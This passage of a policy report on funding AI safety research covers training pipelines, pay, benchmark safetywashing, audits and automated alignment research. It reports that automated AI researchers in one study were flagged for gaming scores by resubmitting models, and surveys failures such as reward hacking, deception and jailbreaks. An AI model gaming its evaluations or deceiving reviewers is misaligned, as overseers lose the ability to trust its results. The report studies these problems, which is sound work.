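Some rejected applicants stay interested. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the 2,200 applicants had applied before. A study that followed rejected applicants could also show how many entered the field by another route.

### Doctoral centres

Governments more often pay for doctorates. In 2019 the British government put £100 million into 16 centres for doctoral training in AI, to train about 1,000 students. One of them, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, specialises in safe and trusted AI. In 2023 the government put another £117 million into 12 centres, including one at York on the safety of autonomous systems.

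The first round cost the government about £100,000 a student, roughly as much as three extra MATS fellows, and the full cost was higher because universities and companies also contributed. A doctorate gives students much longer to develop their own ideas than a MATS fellowship does, but the first students started four-year programmes in 2019, so few have had time to become research leaders. Counting their theses would show what the centres produced, but not what the same students would have studied if the centres hadn't existed.

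North American figures suggest that a lack of applicants is not limiting doctoral training. The Computing Research Association tracked 63 departments and found that international applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025 and domestic ones by 44%. New computer science enrolments nevertheless fell by 15% in 2025. The departments awarded a record number of doctorates that year, but mostly to students who had enrolled in 2020–2022. The smaller 2025 intake will mean fewer graduates around 2030, unless a larger share of students finish.

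Protected studentships could fill some of those places if departments cut them for lack of money. They would help less if students couldn't get visas. More than half of the people who earned American doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 came from abroad, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) predicts that government restrictions will reduce international numbers. A fund that opened in 2027 would not produce its first doctoral graduates until about 2031.

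### From university to industry

According to Stanford HAI, 65% of new AI doctoral graduates in North America went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. The commonly cited figure of nearly 70% was correct for 2020 but is now out of date.

| Year | New AI PhDs with a known job in these sectors | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 (49%) | 72 | 6 |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 (70%) | 61 | 5 |
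| 2022 | 362 | 280 (77%) | 79 | 3 |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 (65%) | 145 | 9 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new graduates entering academia rose by 66, while the number entering industry rose by only 8. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against an academic "brain drain". The figures are good evidence that universities were hiring more new graduates, but they cover only first jobs. They don't include professors who leave for companies, or later moves to industry by graduates who first take a short university post.

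The shift may already have reversed. According to the CRA, the share of new American doctoral graduates in all computing subjects who went into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, the 65% figure is too low for 2025.

All of these percentages come from a CRA survey that covers only some graduates. On average, 73% of American institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), and departments often don't know where their graduates went. The definition of AI affects the figures even more. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports 4,854 American graduates with "AI-relevant" doctorates in 2022, about 13 times the number in the table for that year. This broader group includes many mathematicians and computer scientists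 who could move into AI safety but may never have considered it.

### Pay and computing power

The obvious reason to choose industry is pay. These figures are approximate, and the fellowship stipend is converted to a yearly rate.

| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| UK-funded doctoral student, 2025–26 | £20,780 (about $28,000), untaxed |
| MATS fellow, summer 2026 | $65,000, plus housing and meals |
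| Senior technical post at AISI | Up to about £145,000 ($193,000) |
| Top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Researcher at a leading AI company | Often $300,000 or more, before shares |

A few researchers earn far more. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. No public fund could compete with that, and trying would be a mistake.

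A public employer doesn't have to match every offer, because some researchers will take less money to publish freely, work on a problem they care about or advise a government. Raising 50 salaries by $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year. That is about 9% of AISI's planned budget before the October 2026 increase, but three quarters of the $10 million that CAISI receives. CAISI could therefore do little about pay without a larger budget, even if Congress removed every limit on salaries.

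Computing power is easier to provide. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, up from $1,000 a week (about $4,300 a month) in the summer. If a leading AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $8,000 pays for about four running all month.

Four chips are enough for many experiments on small, downloadable models, such as tracing how a model stores a fact, but far too few to train a model like those the leading companies sell. Researchers who want to study a company's unreleased models also need its permission, which a grant can't secure. Because of these limits, industry would keep an advantage even if public salaries doubled.

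### Technical staff in government

Governments need some of these researchers themselves. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) argues that governments have set goals for AI policy that depend on technical methods and staff they lack. Suppose a law requires a developer to show that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer submits test results in which the model refused every request. An official with technical training might ask whether the testers tried rewording the requests or retraining the model to stop refusing. Without such an official, the regulator has to accept the developer's interpretation of the results.

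Reuel and colleagues cite a 2017 source that put the share of AI doctoral graduates entering government below 1%. By 2024 it had risen to 2%, but only nine people in the table above took government jobs, up from three in 2022. In 2025, 44 of the 1,515 American computing graduates whose jobs were known (2.9%) went into government.

These figures understate government hiring, because governments also recruit people without doctorates and people from companies. Britain's AISI had just over 100 technical staff by August 2026. The US government ran a recruitment drive after a presidential order on AI in October 2023, and reported more than 250 hires a year later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration dismissed many recent recruits across the government soon afterwards, so it is unclear how many of those hires remain. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, still struggles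 to hire.

Placement programmes can give an office an adviser within months, which is faster than permanent hiring and does not require a new post. Reuel and colleagues mention TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship, which both place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices. Horizon also places them in federal agencies and think tanks. However, an adviser may also leave within months, and the office then has to find another.

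The source of funding can also be a problem. Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, and in 2023 critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI was paying for advisers to the politicians who would regulate it. Horizon replied that it didn't direct its fellows' work. A public fund with the same purpose would avoid much of that suspicion, but a hostile administration could close it.

### Is money the bottleneck?

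The number of new researchers depends on whichever resource runs out first. Suppose a country has money to train 200 fellows a year, 60 mentors who can each take two, and 50 research jobs for people who finish. It can train only 120 people and employ only 50. Funding 30 more jobs would add 30 researchers, but more training money would add none because the country already has more than it can use.

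For technical AI safety, money for training no longer looks like the main constraint. At Kidd's cost per fellow, 1,000 extra fellows a year would cost about $41 million, or 2% of what philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Kidd described MATS as well funded when he asked for money for an autumn cohort, and that cohort opened for applications a few months later.

Mentors are a more plausible limit, but their number at MATS has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, according to its review of that cohort, and about 100 mentors for 120 fellows by summer 2026. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four recent cohorts, so there is no sign that growth lowered the fellows' quality, though more generous ratings could hide a decline.

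If each mentor takes only one or two fellows, a much larger programme will need many more mentors. A programme that trained 1,000 fellows a year in three equal cohorts would need about 280 mentors per cohort at the 2026 ratio. That equals a quarter of everyone estimated to be working full time on AI safety in 2025, many of whom don't do research. Growth on that scale would require mentors to take more fellows each, or many more experienced researchers to join from other fields.

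The shortage of experienced people also affects the organisations that might hire former fellows. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025 but ended the year with a research team of 17. It reports an "urgent demand" for research managers, operations staff and others whose main work isn't research, and planned a new fellowship track for them. Kidd wanted to set up a one- or two-year residency for senior researchers. Coefficient Giving, which says staff time limits its grantmaking, has taken MATS fellows as junior grantmakers, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

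People who think the field lacks money and people who think it lacks senior researchers are partly talking about different periods. A funder with $10 million to spend this year may not find ten people who can each run a new research group. But people learn to lead by spending several years in paid research jobs, so money committed for five or ten years can relieve a shortage that a one-year grant can't, unless AI systems take over enough research in the meantime to change which people the field needs.

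Computing power limits a smaller set of projects. A team training models to test whether they learn to deceive may need a lot of it, while a lawyer drafting inspection rules needs almost none. Money may still be the main shortage in ethics research, where at least one funder, the European AI & Society Fund, did not lack applicants. A funder should ask which shortage applies to the field it supports.

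### When companies hire the trainees

A fund that pays for training but not for later posts may end up supplying AI companies with staff. If it pays for 100 doctorates in AI safety and the graduates follow the 2024 pattern, about 65 will join companies, and only some of those will work on safety. A student who learned to train large models in order to study deception can use much the same skills to make models more capable, and a capability team may be the first to offer a job.

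There is a little direct evidence that people trained in safety research move to capability work. In a 2024 alumni survey, MATS listed three former fellows under capability work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, though one described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third was at a programme for start-ups meant to improve safety. Three people are very few for a programme of this size, but alumni who have left safety work may be less willing to answer the survey, and the category leaves out people whose safety research also improves products.

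Researchers who leave for AI companies may still do good there. Safety methods only protect people once developers use them, and an engineer trained in alignment is more likely to notice when a new training technique rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. Company staff can also study models that outsiders never see. Some may later return to public institutions with experience they couldn't have gained there.

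How much good formerly funded students do depends on their job and their influence. An engineer who can delay a release after a failed safety test may achieve more than another university researcher would. An engineer who only speeds up model training probably brings dangerous AI closer, whatever they studied. Alumni surveys mostly record where people work, not what they changed there, so funders can't yet tell which case is more common.

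A funder could also pay for training on the condition that students then work in the field. The US government's CyberCorps programme pays for degrees in cybersecurity, and graduates must work in government for as long as they received the scholarship. An AI version could accept work at a university or a non-profit laboratory as well. But the condition works only if the jobs exist. When the federal government froze hiring in 2025, some CyberCorps graduates couldn't find qualifying posts and faced having to repay their scholarships as loans.

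## How can protected research stagnate, and what can prevent it?

A protected field can stall even if nobody takes its money. Its budget can stay fixed while the rest of AI research grows, as AISI's planned allocation did until October 2026. Grants can end before researchers have results, and funders can narrow what they will support. Researchers can relabel work they would have done anyway, or lose contact with the systems they are supposed to study.

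### Short grants, narrower topics and older systems

Suppose a research group spends the first six months of every grant hiring and the last six applying for the next one. A two-year grant leaves 12 months for research (50%), while a five-year grant leaves 48 months (80%). Short grants also favour questions with quick answers. A group can find out in three months whether a known attack works on a new model, but not whether a training method keeps models honest over several generations.

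A funder can spend all of its protected money and still narrow the field. AISI did this when it dropped bias from its remit, as did Dutch funders when they steered ethics research towards industrial competitiveness. Total spending would not reveal this narrowing, because the researchers who remain eligible may be doing well. Funders would have to publish their spending by topic for outsiders to notice.

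Safety research can also fall behind the AI systems it studies. Much of the field relies on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test a model only in single, isolated exchanges. Companies now sell agents that carry out long series of actions, and an agent that refuses a harmful request in one message might still complete it in 20 smaller steps. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of benchmark developers, lists rapid obsolescence as a known fault of safety benchmarks. A grant that ends when the benchmark is published does not fund updates to it.

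### Safetywashing

Relabelling is harder to detect because the relabelled work is real research and may be very good. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for signs of it in safety benchmarks. If models score better on a "safety" test only because they are more capable, a laboratory can present ordinary capability research as progress on safety.

They first scored 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most:

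capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's standardised score on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

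Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly adds little new information. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
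| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
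| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and a benchmark's topic alone did not show whether it was one of them. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always claims 60% confidence, while Model B answers 90% correctly and always claims 95%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is slightly overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate:

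- Model A: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Model B: 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925

B gets the better score although its calibration is worse. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A researcher with a grant to improve calibration could therefore report success by Brier score just by switching to a larger model.

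Ren and colleagues suggested that grant applications are one cause of safetywashing, because researchers may describe capability work in terms of safety to appeal to funders. They did not measure how often this happens. They also suggested two other causes, public relations and a habit of counting anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. A benchmark's creators can't easily prevent its misuse. BBQ includes a set of unambiguous questions as a control, but developers including Google DeepMind have reported scores on that set as evidence of safety.

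### Objections and later studies

Commenters raised good objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post presenting the study's results. The correlations depend on which models the researchers choose. Newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training, so capability and safety can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with unusual amounts of safety training. A co-author agreed that the figures showed no causal link and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models grow.

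The other objection was that a correlation ignores the size of the effect. If three increasingly capable models score 70.0, 70.1 and 70.2 on a safety test, capability and score are perfectly correlated, but the difference is too small for a company to advertise as a safety breakthrough.

Later work supports the first objection. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so an audit based on a few models could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

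Wang and colleagues also found that a useless model could do well on R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. They found that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. BBQ's accuracy score, for example, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. Its average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ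 question asks which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the passage doesn't reveal the answer. A model may get this wrong because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

Desai and colleagues point out that safety may consist of several largely unrelated properties, so low agreement among safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad. But a funder can't treat "safety improved by 10 points" as meaningful without knowing which test produced the number.

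### Auditing a floor share

These results matter most for floor shares, because a company that must spend a third of its research budget on safety can comply by renaming projects. Regulators may be able to verify some of what a company does with its chips. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

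An auditor could start by asking for a comparison of the same model with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues thought voluntary norms of this kind were too weak because later researchers drifted away from them. A funder, however, can make the comparison a condition of payment. If the company has only compared an old model with a new one, the auditor can estimate how much of the improvement came from capability. Suppose each extra point on a capability scale normally brings 5 points on a truthfulness test. A new model that gains 2 capability points and 11 truthfulness points has gained only 1 truthfulness point more than expected, which could easily be noise.

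Auditors can check a company's reported safety spending by examining a random sample of projects. Suppose a company reports that 33% of its research budget goes to safety, spread over 200 projects of equal cost. The auditors examine 40 of these at random and find that 10 are ordinary capability research. The best estimate of the true safety share is then about 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 20–29%, which is entirely below the reported figure.

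The computing need not cost much, though skilled auditors would cost far more. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced chips, which would cost about $2,600 to rent at $2.50 an hour. They have released their data, so the creator of a new benchmark could test it on some of the same models for less.

A correlation with capability should prompt questions but not decide eligibility by itself. Tests for dangerous abilities measure capability on purpose, and Ren and colleagues left such diagnostic tests out of their argument. An auditor who rejected everything related to capability would exclude forecasting of new abilities, which specialists rated the most promising area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Work on labour conditions or liability law has no benchmark, so experts would have to read it to judge it.

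Funders also have good reason not to tie researchers' grants to benchmark scores, because doing so would give researchers a strong incentive to chase small gains that might be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Automated safety research

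Protected funding could also become outdated if AI systems take over some of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week recovering 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The result may have had little practical value, since a headline in The Decoder said it "vanished in production".

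Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten problems:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
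| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Lies when put under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a scoring rule without doing what the user wants |
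| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The copies could read one another's results. They were not allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

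The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gave (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.49. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

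The best methods worked on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour and did more than exploit a particular test.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose their own methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

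The comparison favours the automated researchers in several ways. They could revise their ideas after every run, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The automated result for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the three authors also worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model they tested.

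The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $4 figure excludes the chips for training and the cost of building the benchmarks. Anthropic's earlier experiment cost $22 an hour including training, about a seventh of the human rate.

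Cheap automated research could make the field look productive while its ideas become narrower. Of the methods that the automated researchers proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. The methods closely followed the existing literature. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, mostly cases in which an automated researcher resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

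In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) expect more serious trouble with questions that have no clear test. They argue that people can easily check whether code runs, but often misjudge whether a set of experiments shows that an advanced model is safe. AI systems trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice.

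Errors could also be correlated, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, the model will pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that hides the danger, the model will pass them all at least 10% of the time. A funder who treated the ten passes as independent evidence would be far too confident that the model is safe.

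Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about future research and do not measure how often such errors occur. Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument and limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. They also expect alignment research to slow relative to capability research, because the remaining failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment long and expensive.

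### Should a salary fund also buy compute and model access?

A fund that pays only for staff could not buy this cheap automated research. Suppose it gives a group $200,000, of which $150,000 pays for one researcher for a year. The other $50,000 would buy 12,500 hours of automated research at $4 an hour, or about 2,300 hours at $22, but only four months of a second researcher at the same salary. The computing is probably the better purchase for a problem with good benchmarks, but it would be nearly useless for a study of how nurses use a hospital's AI system.

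Money for computing should therefore be optional, and funders should also pay for what automated researchers need from people. New tests matter most, because without a test an automated researcher has no score to improve. Experienced people also have to check the results, and funders will still need to fund training for junior researchers, even if a machine can do their first projects more cheaply.

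Some experiments need access to unreleased models, which a grant alone can't secure. For example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

A public fund could negotiate access to companies' models for all its grantees, which would give it more bargaining power than a single professor. The agreement should let researchers publish unfavourable results and prevent a company from ending access because of them. Companies could reasonably ask for time to fix a dangerous weakness before publication. The fund would still depend on the companies, and much of its computing money would go to the firms whose products it studies. Research on openly available models avoids that dependence, but those models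 may lack the abilities that cause the most concern.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funding falls behind AI research | Floor share | Safety loses money when the larger budget shrinks, and relabelling becomes more tempting |
| Grants end before results | Terms of five years or more | Money stays with projects that events have overtaken |
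| The funder narrows the scope | Independent panel with a say over topics | Members may favour their own approaches |
| New money replaces old money | Rule that it must add to existing spending | Past spending is hard to measure |
| Researchers relabel existing work | Published definition and audits | Auditors cost money and will wrongly exclude some good work |
| Researchers lose contact with current systems | Computing budgets and access agreements | Dependence on AI companies |
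| Weak or outdated work continues | Review dates | Researchers face uncertainty, and opponents get a chance to close the fund |

A guaranteed minimum share of a budget should come with an audit, although a small fund may find that too expensive. A fixed sum needs less auditing of the larger budget, because nobody has to calculate what share of it counts as safety, but it won't keep up with AI spending unless the funder raises it.

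Long grants make it harder for research to change direction. The last three years of a five-year grant awarded in 2024 would fall after automated researchers became useful. A funder could reduce the problem by deciding on renewal two years before the money runs out. Researchers would then have time to finish or find another job, and the funder could still end a project that was no longer worthwhile. Grantees should also be free to move money from salaries to computing as prices change.

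An independent panel offers limited protection if officials still write the call for proposals. The panel can choose the best project on cyber-attacks, but it can't fund one on discrimination if the call excludes that subject. It also needs its own operating budget. According to Dolan and colleagues, the working group that advised the American genetics programme was funded from the administrative budgets of the agencies it advised, which left it in a weak position when it wanted more autonomy.

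Rules to stop new funding from replacing existing spending need a baseline. A government could let a research council's researchers receive money from a new fund of 50 units only if the council keeps spending at least 20 units a year on safety. If the baseline is last year's spending, a council that expects the rule has a reason to cut its spending first. An average over several earlier years is harder to manipulate. The baseline should also rise with inflation, or the council can reduce its real contribution every year without breaking the rule.

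### The case against permanent protection

The best argument against permanent protection is that it can keep money in weak projects when other uses would be better. Suppose a fund must spend 50 units of money a year. It puts 30 into strong projects that produce 4 units of benefit for each unit spent, and 20 into weak ones that produce 0.5. If other public programmes would produce 2, moving the weak projects' money to them would add 20 × 1.5 = 30 units of benefit. But officials who can move that money may also cut the strong projects, losing 2 units of benefit for each unit of money they move. Protection is worthwhile in this example only if officials would otherwise take more than 15 of the 30 units spent on strong projects.

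Supporters of a protected fund will tend to think that officials would otherwise cut good work, while critics will point to its weak projects, and both can be right. Letting the fund carry unspent money forward would help, because its managers would no longer have to support a poor project to avoid losing part of their budget.

The value of particular research can also fall quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should focus on problems that building larger models will not solve. Scores on some older tests of whether small changes to a text confuse a model now mostly track general capability. A fund permanently reserved for that problem would keep paying for research that developers already do for commercial reasons. Reserving money for a broad purpose, such as preventing serious harm from AI, lets researchers move to new problems without losing their funding.

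Even research with a broad purpose can become less urgent, as AIDS research did in the United States when treatment improved. A decade without major AI incidents would not prove that AI was safe, so a review every five years should examine whether the fund still finds good projects, whether other funders would now support them, and whether developers use the results. The reviewers should not come from the department that would keep any money saved by cutting the fund, or from the groups that receive its grants.
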